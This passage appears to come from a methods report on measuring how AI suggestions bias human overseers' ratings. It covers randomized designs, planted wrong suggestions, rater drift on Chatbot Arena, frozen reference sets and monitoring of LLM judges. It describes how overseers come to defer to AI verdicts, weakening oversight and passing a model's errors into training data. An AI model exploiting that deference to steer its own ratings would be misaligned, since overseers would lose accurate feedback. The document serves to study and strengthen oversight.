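The design therefore estimates only part of E. Suppose that experienced overseers who can see suggestions rate outputs 0.35 points higher than unexposed raters, and that hiding the suggestions from a random half of these overseers lowers that half's ratings by 0.12 points. The remaining 0.23 points come from the overseers' history with the model. Suggestions may sway newcomers more or less than veterans, so a developer who wants to know the effect on each group should randomize within each.

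Some overseers will ignore the suggestions. The developer should still compare everyone who could see them with everyone who couldn't, because dropping those who ignored them would bring back the original bias. If the groups differ by 0.12 and 60% of the first group looked at the suggestions, the average effect on those who looked is 0.12/0.60 = 0.20. This assumes that the suggestions had no effect on overseers who didn't look.

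### What the developer has to record

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when data can reveal the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. In its model, a system uses a case's features X to make a prediction Ŷ, and the outcome Y depends on both X and Ŷ. For a developer, X is the output under review, Ŷ is the assistant's suggested score and Y is the overseer's rating.

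The developer must record the predictions, but even then the data generally cannot separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the case if the system always makes the same prediction for the same features. Suppose an assistant always suggests the score x that an output deserves, and overseers always give x. They may be judging for themselves or copying the assistant. Both explanations fit every rating, but if a new assistant suggested x + 1, independent overseers would still give x, while copiers would give x + 1.

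The developer can measure how much suggestions influence overseers' ratings by changing some suggestions at random. If it raises randomly chosen suggestions by 0.5 and the ratings of those outputs rise by 0.2, then overseers pass on 40% of a change in the suggestion. Hiding suggestions at random instead measures the effect of seeing a suggestion at all.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found that the effect can be identified without deliberate randomization if the predictions depend on the features in a more complex way than the outcome otherwise does, or if the predictions are discrete. For example, an assistant that suggests "pass" above a score of 0.50 gives opposite advice on outputs scoring 0.49 and 0.51. Those outputs are almost equally good, so a jump in overseers' ratings at that point probably comes from the advice. Both methods require assumptions about how ratings would vary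 without suggestions. A developer who controls the display can avoid these assumptions by randomizing who sees the suggestions.

Ignoring the suggestions has a cost that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate. Suppose a reward model learns to predict ratings from outputs alone while one assistant is in use, and the developer then replaces the assistant. If overseers pass on a fraction α of any change in the suggestions, the reward model's expected squared error rises by

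α² × (average squared difference between the two assistants' suggestions)

With α at 0.4 and suggestions that differ by 1.5 points, the increase is 0.16 × 2.25 = 0.36. If the suggestions are identical, there is no increase, however strongly they influence overseers. A model in a performatively stable loop can therefore predict its overseers' ratings very well even when its suggestions largely determine them.

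For each rating, the developer should log the exact suggestion, the assistant's version, whether the overseer could see the suggestion, and the probability that the software would show it. Without that probability, an analyst cannot correct for a display rule that favoured certain kinds of outputs.

### How far annotators follow suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's suggestions change the labels people give and how good the model appears to be. They recruited 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, the workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and community support in New York, using a list of 20 themes. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text attributed to an AI, or as highlighted options. Each worker took part in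 only one condition, and five workers labelled each excerpt.

Without suggestions, a majority of workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices. One theme, "Basing decisions on data", went from 4 excerpts to 19 when workers saw the suggestions as plain text.

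Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as the correct answers for grading GPT-4. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that it found, was 0.47 against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against the assisted workers' labels, although GPT-4's own labels were the same both times. The score of a second model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions.

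A developer could easily miss this effect. Assisted workers felt more confident than unassisted workers and did not fail basic comprehension checks significantly more often. They weren't rushing either, since they spent longer on each excerpt, though they also had an extra question to answer. Taking suggestions from a different model may not solve the problem, because Llama and GPT-4 agreed with each other more than either agreed with unassisted people. Llama scored 0.62 when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against GPT-4's labels.

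Experts may be just as susceptible, though the evidence is thinner. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to assign 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist worked on one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. They worked at 96 words a minute without suggestions and 225 with them.

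The reported p-value is about 10⁻¹⁴, but it is calculated as if the 176 paragraphs were independent, when only four people produced them. The four specialists' agreement rose by 18.7, 34.1, 2.6 and 55.4 percentage points. A t-test on these four numbers gives a t-statistic of about 2.5, below the 3.18 needed for significance at the 5% level. However, all four specialists had seen GPT-4's suggestions on other interviews before they did their unassisted work. If some of that influence persisted, the true effect is larger than the difference Choi and colleagues measured.

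### Studies that found little bias

In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) judged the bias in their study negligible. Five medical experts and four teaching experts marked reasoning steps, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence, in students' written diagnoses. Three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts received suggestions from a model, and the others never did.

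Experts who saw the model's suggestions agreed with the model more than experts who didn't, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But pairs in which only one expert saw suggestions agreed about as well as pairs in which neither did, and the two groups used each label about equally often. Experts accepted only a little over half of the suggestions.

The model in this study was mediocre, and the experts had already annotated hundreds of similar texts without help. Both facts probably made its suggestions easier to resist than GPT-4's were for crowd workers new to the task. Even so, a difference of 0.1 could matter to a developer trying to detect small improvements between model versions.

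Another reassuring study is harder to interpret. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 21 students into three groups to label tweets about pandemic measures. Students labelled 71% of the test tweets correctly without suggestions, 91% with suggestions from a fixed model, and 83% with suggestions from a model updated with their own labels. Those who saw suggestions accepted about 70% of them in both rounds, so they did not become less critical over time.

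However, the test tweets came from the data used to develop the model, and its suggestions for them were 94% to 97% correct. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading the tweet would have easily beaten the unassisted group. The model was right only about 68% of the time on new tweets, and the study does not compare the groups' accuracy on those tweets.

*Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's explanations improved both agreement and accuracy among eleven volunteers looking for hidden advertising on Instagram. Greater agreement is weak evidence of quality when the raters consult the same chatbot.

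### Planting wrong suggestions

Help and conformity both bring overseers closer to the model. They have opposite effects on accuracy only where the model is wrong. Suppose that 80% of suggestions are right, that a right suggestion raises overseers' accuracy by 10 percentage points, and that a wrong one lowers it by 15. The net effect is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points

A developer who looks only at average accuracy will conclude that the suggestions help. The table shows how the errors change if overseers give 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts and would get 70% right without help.

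| | Errors where the model is right (800 outputs) | Errors where the model is wrong (200 outputs) | All errors | Share that match the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 240 | 60 | 300 | 20% |
| With suggestions | 160 | 90 | 250 | 36% |

Overseers make fewer errors with suggestions, but more than a third of the remaining errors match the model's. Taking a majority vote increases that share. If five overseers judge each output and their errors are otherwise independent, voting removes most of the mistakes unrelated to the suggestions but a smaller share of those the suggestions caused. About 128 wrong verdicts remain, and 81 of them (64%) match the model's. Without suggestions, about 163 would remain, and 33 of them (20%) would match.

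If the next model learned to reproduce the majority verdicts exactly, it would make fewer errors than if it had trained on unassisted verdicts, but it would repeat 81 of its predecessor's 200 errors instead of 33. It would also include them in its own suggestions to overseers, who may by then have seen the same mistake many times. If wrong suggestions push overseers' accuracy on some kind of output below 50%, adding more voters makes the majority verdicts on it less accurate.

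A developer can measure help and conformity separately by deliberately including wrong suggestions. For each output in a set with known correct verdicts, the software randomly shows the overseer a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. The gain in overseers' accuracy from correct suggestions, compared with none, measures help, and the loss from wrong ones measures the harm from conformity.

Planting suggestions separates their effect from the difficulty of the task, because every output has the same chance of receiving each kind of suggestion. Comparing overseers' accuracy on the model's natural successes and failures would confuse the two, because the outputs that a model misjudges are often hard for people too. As with a reference set, the correct verdicts should come from an outcome audit where possible.

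The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. In a 2025 experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors in which digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those they could recognise only by applying the task's definitions. A developer who planted only wrong digits would greatly overestimate how well overseers catch errors.

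All the participants saw suggestions, so the experiment measures how often people catch errors but not how many errors they would have made without suggestions. It does show how some changes to the task affect checking. Participants who had to supply the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion rejected fewer of them. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made little difference, which should reassure developers who worry that planted errors will change how overseers treat later suggestions.

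Planted errors should be rare, and the developer should keep the resulting ratings out of the training data. Overseers should know in advance that some suggestions will be deliberately wrong.

### Assisted rating at Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a human involved. It recommends attending to how the assistant presents its help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

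Jain and colleagues had raters check individual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker also searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. The researchers therefore looked for help that would improve human judgment on these sentences.

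Raters were divided into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts together were right on about 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. But on sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, so a comparison of average accuracy would have shown little effect from this form of help.

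Showing raters only search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked better. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters were 79.3% accurate, a significant gain over the 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who wants to keep some assistance should probably start with search results and quotations. But the AI still selects the quotations, and raters may not notice if it has left out the decisive source.

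The benefit had disappeared by a later round, when unassisted raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence alone no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly less accurate. Some of the unassisted raters had used the assistant in earlier rounds, so they may have improved by learning from it as well as through practice.

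Jain and colleagues also report 91.3% accuracy from relying on the AI where it was confident and on raters who saw its evidence where it was not. The same arrangement with unassisted raters had given 89.3%. But the assisted ratings came later, from a pool that included people who had already practised the task. In the last round, the arrangement reached 90.3% with unassisted raters, so practice may explain part of the gain. Randomly assigning raters to assisted and unassisted groups over the same period would separate the effect of assistance from that of practice.

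They describe an earlier system, OpenAI's CriticGPT, as a mixed success. It outperformed individual humans, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. A developer testing a similar assistant should therefore include the AI alone in the comparison. If assisted overseers only match the AI, their approval may add little information to its verdict.

### Items, overseers or teams

The most precise design randomizes by item, so that each overseer sees suggestions for some outputs and not for others. Each overseer's severity then affects both conditions and cancels out of the comparison. Suppose 50 overseers each rate 200 outputs, half with suggestions, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 after accounting for the overseer and the output. The 95% margin of error for the suggestions' effect is about 0.04 points if they affect all overseers alike. If the developer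 instead assigns 25 overseers to each condition, severity no longer cancels, and the margin is at least 0.28 points with the same spread in severity as in the earlier examples.

But item-level assignment misses carry-over, the influence of past suggestions on ratings made without suggestions. Suppose overseers who have never seen suggestions give an average rating of 5.00. Overseers in the experiment average 5.30 on outputs with suggestions and 5.12 on outputs without, because they have absorbed some of the assistant's habits. Comparing ratings within the experiment gives an effect of 0.18, although the suggestions raised ratings by 0.30.

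In the study by Schulz and colleagues, carry-over differed between medicine and teaching. During one phase with suggestions, agreement with the model was 0.14 higher among experts who saw them than in the control group, in both fields. After the suggestions stopped, the difference was still 0.07 in medicine but only 0.02 in teaching. Each group contained only two or three people, so individual habits could explain the contrast just as well as differences between the fields could.

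Assigning each overseer to one condition for the whole experiment captures carry-over but requires more people. The developer can recover some precision by having everyone rate a batch of outputs beforehand and comparing how much each group's ratings change. The developer can also combine the two designs by never showing suggestions to one group and showing them to another group for a random half of its outputs. The gap between the groups' ratings on outputs without suggestions measures carry-over, which is 5.12 − 5.00 = 0.12 in the example.

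Randomizing by overseer can still fail if colleagues talk. An overseer who sees the suggestions may explain the assistant's reasoning at a meeting, and a colleague who doesn't see them may adopt it. This spillover raises the unassisted group's ratings and makes the suggestions' effect look smaller. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a prediction affects only the case it concerns and leave spillover for future work.

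Assigning whole teams solves the problem as long as the teams are separate, but it makes the estimate less precise because teammates tend to give similar ratings. In teams of ten, a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' ratings multiplies the estimate's variance by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 200 overseers provide only about as much information as 105 independent ones.

Team assignment alone also gives only the total effect. Two-stage randomization can measure spillover separately. The developer first draws lots to decide whether none, half or all of a team's members will see suggestions. In the teams where half will, a second draw decides which members. The results might look like this:

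| Share of the team with suggestions | Mean rating by members with suggestions | Mean rating by members without |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.00 |
| Half | 5.30 | 5.10 |
| All | 5.35 | – |

Team members without suggestions rate 0.10 points higher if half their colleagues have them, which is the spillover. Giving suggestions to everyone raises ratings by 0.35 points, but the gap between members with and without suggestions in mixed teams is 0.20, so an experiment run only within mixed teams would have missed more than two-fifths of the effect. The design still assumes that teams do not influence each other. If the company rewrites its rating guidelines in response to what assisted overseers report, the change will affect every team and cancel out of all these comparisons.

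### The Swedish mammography trial

The most developed experiment of this kind comes from breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women whose scans were randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. In standard reading, two radiologists examine every scan. In the AI-supported group, software assessed each scan first. It sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*), and it gave the radiologists decision support.

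Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the standard group, with the same specificity (98.5%) in both. To calculate these percentages, the researchers had to count the cancers that the radiologists missed, and they used interval cancers for this. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The screening radiologists do not decide this outcome, so if they had deferred to software that overlooked a certain kind of tumour, many of those tumours would still have appeared later as interval cancers.

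There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and did so, but it did not establish a reduction. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, so even a very large trial had few of the events that mattered most. A developer who audits for rare but serious failures will face the same difficulty.

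The results look more favourable when judged by the number of cancers detected. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the trial's rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, with 44.2% less reading work. Including interval cancers, the totals are about 7.95 and 6.76. Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have had almost equal numbers of cancers to find. The AI-supported group's extra diagnoses must therefore be largely of cancers that would otherwise have come to light after the trial's follow-up, or perhaps never. Some of these early diagnoses will have helped patients, but they also raise the percentage of cancers detected at screening. That percentage would be 78.4% even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers and their rate had matched the standard group's 1.76 per 1,000.

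The trial measures the effect of the whole system, because the software decided both how many radiologists read each scan and what help they received. It randomized women, who correspond to items, rather than radiologists. If the same radiologists read scans for both groups, the trial would miss any carry-over from one group to the other.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists during their initial reading. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Developers can similarly collect the overseer's rating before revealing the model's, and send disagreements to a second person. The model's suggestion for that output then can't affect the initial rating, though carry-over from earlier suggestions still can.

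## Tracking ratings across model versions

To tell whether a model has improved over several releases, a developer has to compare ratings from different periods. Between those periods, the model, the raters' standard and the raters' experience will all have changed. The fourth guard is to keep some items the same across releases and subtract any change in their ratings from the model's apparent gain. These items can be stored outputs, as in trend scoring, or old versions of the model that the developer keeps running.

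### Version, date and experience

Suppose a developer releases a version every quarter, and the same raters give successive versions averages of 4.80, 5.00, 5.20 and 5.40. Let q be the change that each new version brings, through its quality or its version-specific error. Let s be the change in the shared standard per quarter, and e the effect of one more quarter's experience with the model. The version number, the date and the raters' experience all go up by one at each release, so

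q + s + e = 0.20

We cannot split this total any further using the ratings alone. An improvement of 0.20 per version with no drift fits them exactly, and so does a decline of 0.10 per version with an upward drift of 0.30. More releases do not help as long as the three keep changing together.

Hiring raters at different dates lets the developer compare people with different amounts of experience in the same quarter, but it does not separate the effect of experience from differences between intakes, because a rater's experience is just the current date minus the date they joined. If people with an extra quarter's experience rate 0.05 points higher, experience may have made them more generous, or each new intake may be 0.05 points stricter than the last. Following the intakes over time does not show which explanation is right, because each fits the ratings with a different value of s. Demographers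 call this the age-period-cohort problem. A developer can avoid it by recruiting everyone at once and randomly assigning the quarter in which each person starts, so that the intakes are alike on average.

Since q is zero for unchanged items, any change in their ratings equals s + e, and there is no need to separate the two. If the ratings of stored outputs rise by 0.15 a quarter, then s + e = 0.15, which leaves 0.05 of the total rise for q.

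### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena kept many old models in service alongside new ones, so researchers could track opinions of unchanged models for more than a year. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models chosen by the site, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A vote for one answer is a comparative judgment, while "both are bad" is an absolute judgment that neither answer is good enough.

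Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models. Each model was either a dated snapshot that a company published as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or a model with a single published set of weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The researchers excluded names like "gemini-pro", which could refer to different models at different times. They also gave each pair its own baseline, so the estimated trend comes only from changes in how people voted on the same two models.

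The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose between these periods in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Meanwhile, the models on the site had improved so much that one drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across all votes, including those on new models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so anyone who measured progress by this share alone would have found none.

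The comparative votes were steadier, at least in 2024. When people chose one answer that year, they picked the stronger model's 66.5% of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). The data are consistent with a total change in this share of up to 1.9 points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its starting level, but there were few votes then, and they covered only a small set of early models.

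Harder prompts could also have produced more rejections. The public data contain no prompt text, but they include labels for language, subject and difficulty. Adjusting for these labels and features of the conversation lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month. For easy English prompts without follow-up questions, the trend was 1.30 points a month.

A company might also have changed a model's settings without changing the model, which would often alter the length of its answers. Among pairs of models whose answer length was stable, the trend was still 1.16 points a month. Changes to the site's interface do not seem to explain the rise either. Between those changes, the trend was 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely Chen and colleagues divided the periods. Traffic surged and rejections jumped in the last week of the data, but without that week the trend is still 1.56 points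 a month. The direction of the drift is therefore much more certain than its exact size.

### Newcomers and frozen references

Ratings of an unchanged product can fall because enthusiasts vote first and sceptics arrive later. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed individual voters through identifiers based on network addresses, and found that people who stayed on the site had become stricter. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. For repeat votes on the same pair from the same identifier, more than a month apart, the estimate was 2.30, though with a standard error of 0.68.

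Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. Among each identifier's first recorded votes, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. A first vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers in August 2024 than in May 2023.

The drift therefore affected new voters too. A developer who had hired new raters for every release would have kept E at zero, but S would still have fallen, and an unchanged model would have seemed to get worse. Comparing new raters with experienced ones would have revealed little of this drift. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely than others to reject both answers, while over the whole period rejections of the same pairs rose by 17.8 points, including the jump in the final week. Experience here means use of the site, since voters did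 not know which models they were judging.

Frozen references did much better, removing about 86% of the upward trend in rejections. For each of 18 models with plenty of votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, it was 0.19 points a month.

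The correction was not perfect. An average of 0.19 points a month adds up to about 2.3 points over a year. After the correction, three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the shared drift did not fit every model equally well.

These references were also looser than stored outputs, because the old models kept answering new prompts. If visitors started asking harder questions, rejections would rise for all models, and the correction would remove that rise along with any change in the voters. Removing both is useful for comparing models, but the monthly changes therefore do not measure the voters' standard alone. Chen and colleagues note that fixed prompts with fixed answers would make a stricter reference.

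### Limits of the Arena evidence

The biggest gap in the data is that nobody recorded which AI systems the voters had used elsewhere. Many people who arrived in 2024 had probably used a chatbot for months before their first recorded vote on the site. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an answer against all their experience of AI, so their standard rises as the whole field improves. This is plausible, but the data cannot separate the effect of better models from anything else that grew steadily over the same months, because the average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line with the date (a correlation of 0.99).

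Voters' standards do not seem to jump after a single encounter with a strong model. Voters who had just seen one were no harsher on the next pair, and were slightly more lenient when Chen and colleagues compared votes by the same person. Controlling the order of outputs within a session would therefore probably not prevent this kind of drift, although it may help with other order effects.

The votes also cannot show whether people raised their standards or noticed more faults. In the paper's model of voting, a person rejects both answers if neither seems to meet their threshold. Rejections increase if people raise their thresholds or if they read more closely, which lowers the perceived quality of answers with hidden faults. Closer reading makes raters more accurate, so a developer may not want to correct for it.

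Some of the rise may also reflect real changes in what people need. Someone who used AI for rough drafts in 2023 may have relied on it for finished work in 2024, and so may have needed better answers. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two figures, one against a fixed standard and one against the current standard. Suppose that raters accept 80% of the new version's answers, compared with 78% for its predecessor a year ago, and that acceptance of unchanged references has fallen by 10 points. By last year's standard, raters would have accepted about 90% of the new version's answers. Comparing that figure with the predecessor's 78% gives a better measure of the model's progress, but the current 80% is more useful for judging whether users are satisfied.

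### Absolute and comparative judgments

If raters become more or less lenient toward all outputs equally, their comparisons between two outputs don't change. This is why the comparative votes on Chatbot Arena could stay steady while the absolute ones drifted.

This protection is incomplete when raters can decline to choose. Suppose a stronger model wins 36 of 60 decisive votes on easy prompts and 32 of 40 on hard ones, for an overall share of 68%. Raters then become stricter, and half of each model's votes on hard prompts turn into "both are bad". The stronger model now wins 36 + 16 = 52 of the remaining 80 votes, or 65%, although nobody's preference between any two answers has changed. Chen and colleagues suggest asking every rater for a forced choice and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. This prevents changes in strictness from altering which comparisons count.

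Individual comparisons can also be noisy. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of these comparisons over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. If such changes are random, a large sample can average them out, but a developer who repeats only a few comparisons could easily mistake them for drift.

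A learned taste for one model's style is a more serious problem, because it does not cancel. Let a and b be the qualities that a rater perceives in answers A and B. Let x measure how much of the style an answer has, and let t be how strongly the rater likes it. A rater prefers A if

(a − b) + t(x_A − x_B) > 0

The second term is zero only if the two answers have equal amounts of the style. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into ratings, treats the left-hand side as the log odds that A wins. If the answers are equally good and the style term is 0.4, A wins 60% of the time. If working with the model doubles the raters' taste for its style, the term becomes 0.8 and A wins 69% of the time. The developer will see a nine-point gain caused by drift, even though the comparison seemed immune to it.

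Style is correlated with winning on public comparison sites. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. With the model and other formatting held constant, a one standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to raising a 50% chance of winning to 54%. The figure fell to 11% when the analysis also included length and features of the language. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive human votes.

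These are associations, and a longer or better organised answer may well deserve to win. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence from outside benchmarks that their adjusted rankings measured capability better than the raw ones. These studies also do not show that voters acquired their tastes by using a particular model.

An experiment on emotional support offers more direct evidence that exposure can change which of two options people prefer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or with another person. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. About two-thirds of all participants had preferred the AI beforehand, so most of the gap seems to come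 from people shifting towards humans after talking to one. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, preferences moved towards AI only when the conversations became personal. Both results concern a choice between AI and humans, and the effect on a choice between two models could be much smaller.

Comparisons may make judges more sensitive to style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges by adding assertive wording to the worse of two answers. The judges' comparisons became much less accurate, while their absolute scores remained reliable. If human raters behave similarly, relying on comparisons alone will better protect a developer against a shift in S but make the ratings more sensitive to style. A developer who collects both kinds of judgment can at least see when they disagree.

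### The two-wave study of research ideas

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) applied a drift correction to an AI system tuned to human ratings. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas from 0 to 10. Six came from a language model, and the seventh was a human-written control based on a published paper. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to tune an automated evaluator, which then chose six ideas from the same pool of 100 candidates for each researcher. The researchers rated these and the unchanged control in a second round, typically about three weeks later.

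Between the rounds, the average rating rose by 0.29 points for the AI ideas and by 0.44 points for the control. Subtracting each researcher's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas gave an average of −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the apparent gain from tuning disappeared once they accounted for drift.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The control's rise was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), and it depended on a few unusual responses. Removing one participant lowered the rise to 0.31, while a stricter rule that removed three participants raised it to 0.48 and made it significant. The corrected gain was far from significant in every version of the analysis, but we would also expect this if the study were too small to detect a modest gain.

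The corrected gain has a standard error of about 0.31. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the usual 5% level, the gain must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 0.85 points here. If the tuning had improved the ideas by 0.29 points, the study would have had only about a 16% chance of finding a significant result. The confidence interval includes 0.29, so a true gain of that size is still possible. With the same design, Zhang and colleagues would have needed roughly 550 researchers for an 80% chance of detecting it.

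Most of this uncertainty seems to come from the control. Each researcher rated only one control, and its average change alone has a standard error of about 0.28. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one person's rating of the same idea must change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed measurement noise. Several controls per person would have reduced this noise, but Zhang and colleagues worried about making the survey longer.

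On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second round had also appeared in the first, which diluted any effect of the new selection. Among ideas that appeared in only one round, the average rating rose by 0.57 points, or 0.12 after correction. Together with the overall rise of 0.29, this implies that ratings of the repeated AI ideas hardly changed.

Those repeated ideas can serve as a second, rough reference set. A third comes from a separate group of 24 researchers who rated all seven of their ideas twice. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.13 points (95% interval −0.24 to 0.51). The estimated gain for the newly selected ideas depends heavily on which reference set the analyst uses.

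| Reference used to estimate drift | Change in its ratings | Gain for new ideas after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| One human-written control per researcher | +0.44 | about +0.1 |
| Seven repeated ideas, rated by a separate group | +0.13 | about +0.4 |
| AI ideas that appeared in both rounds | about 0 | about +0.6 |

None of these estimates is reliable enough to settle the question. The separate group contained no faculty members. The repeated AI ideas were not chosen at random, and since the evaluator had learned from the first ratings, regression to the mean may have slightly lowered the ideas' second ratings. The controls were much better than the AI ideas, and raters' standards can drift differently for strong and weak work. Repeating a control was still the right precaution, because without it Zhang and colleagues would have had no reason to doubt the gain of 0.29. But one control per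 person was too few to show that the gain was false.

### Whether the product or the judge has changed

Many companies use a language model to judge their product's outputs. If the average score drops, the product may have got worse, or the judge's supplier may have updated it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method for telling these apart as the scores come in, using a reference set with human labels that never change. At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen reference item, and the software records the gap between the judge's score and the human label. A decline in the product cannot affect this gap, so a lasting change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed.

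Checking the gap continually with an ordinary significance test produces many false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Li repeated a z-test after every re-score on simulated streams in which nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

Li's method instead accumulates evidence through a series of bets. It begins with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each re-score by

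1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap)

where the gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is the size of the bet, which the software chooses using only earlier re-scores. If the judge has not changed, the current gap equals the usual gap on average. The expected multiplier is then 1, and the total has no tendency to grow. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville implies that the chance of such a total ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone looks at it.

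This total rises when a judge becomes harsher, and a second total with the sign reversed rises when the judge becomes more lenient. Five aspects of quality and two directions give ten totals, so raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. In Li's experiments, the false alarm rate was about 3%.

A separate monitor watches the scores of the product's new outputs for a decline. A judge that has become harsher can also trigger this monitor, so the method waits for a period called the guard window before attributing the decline to the product. Suppose the window is 300 outputs long and the product monitor raises an alarm at output 700. If the reference set has triggered an alarm by output 1,000, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise, the verdict is that the product changed. If both have changed, the verdict is still "judge",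 because the product's scores can't be trusted until the developer recalibrates the judge.

Li tested the method by replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another that scored more leniently. With 200 reference items and a re-score after every fifth output, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It never flagged the product when only the judge had changed, but the design partly guaranteed this, because the product monitor responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

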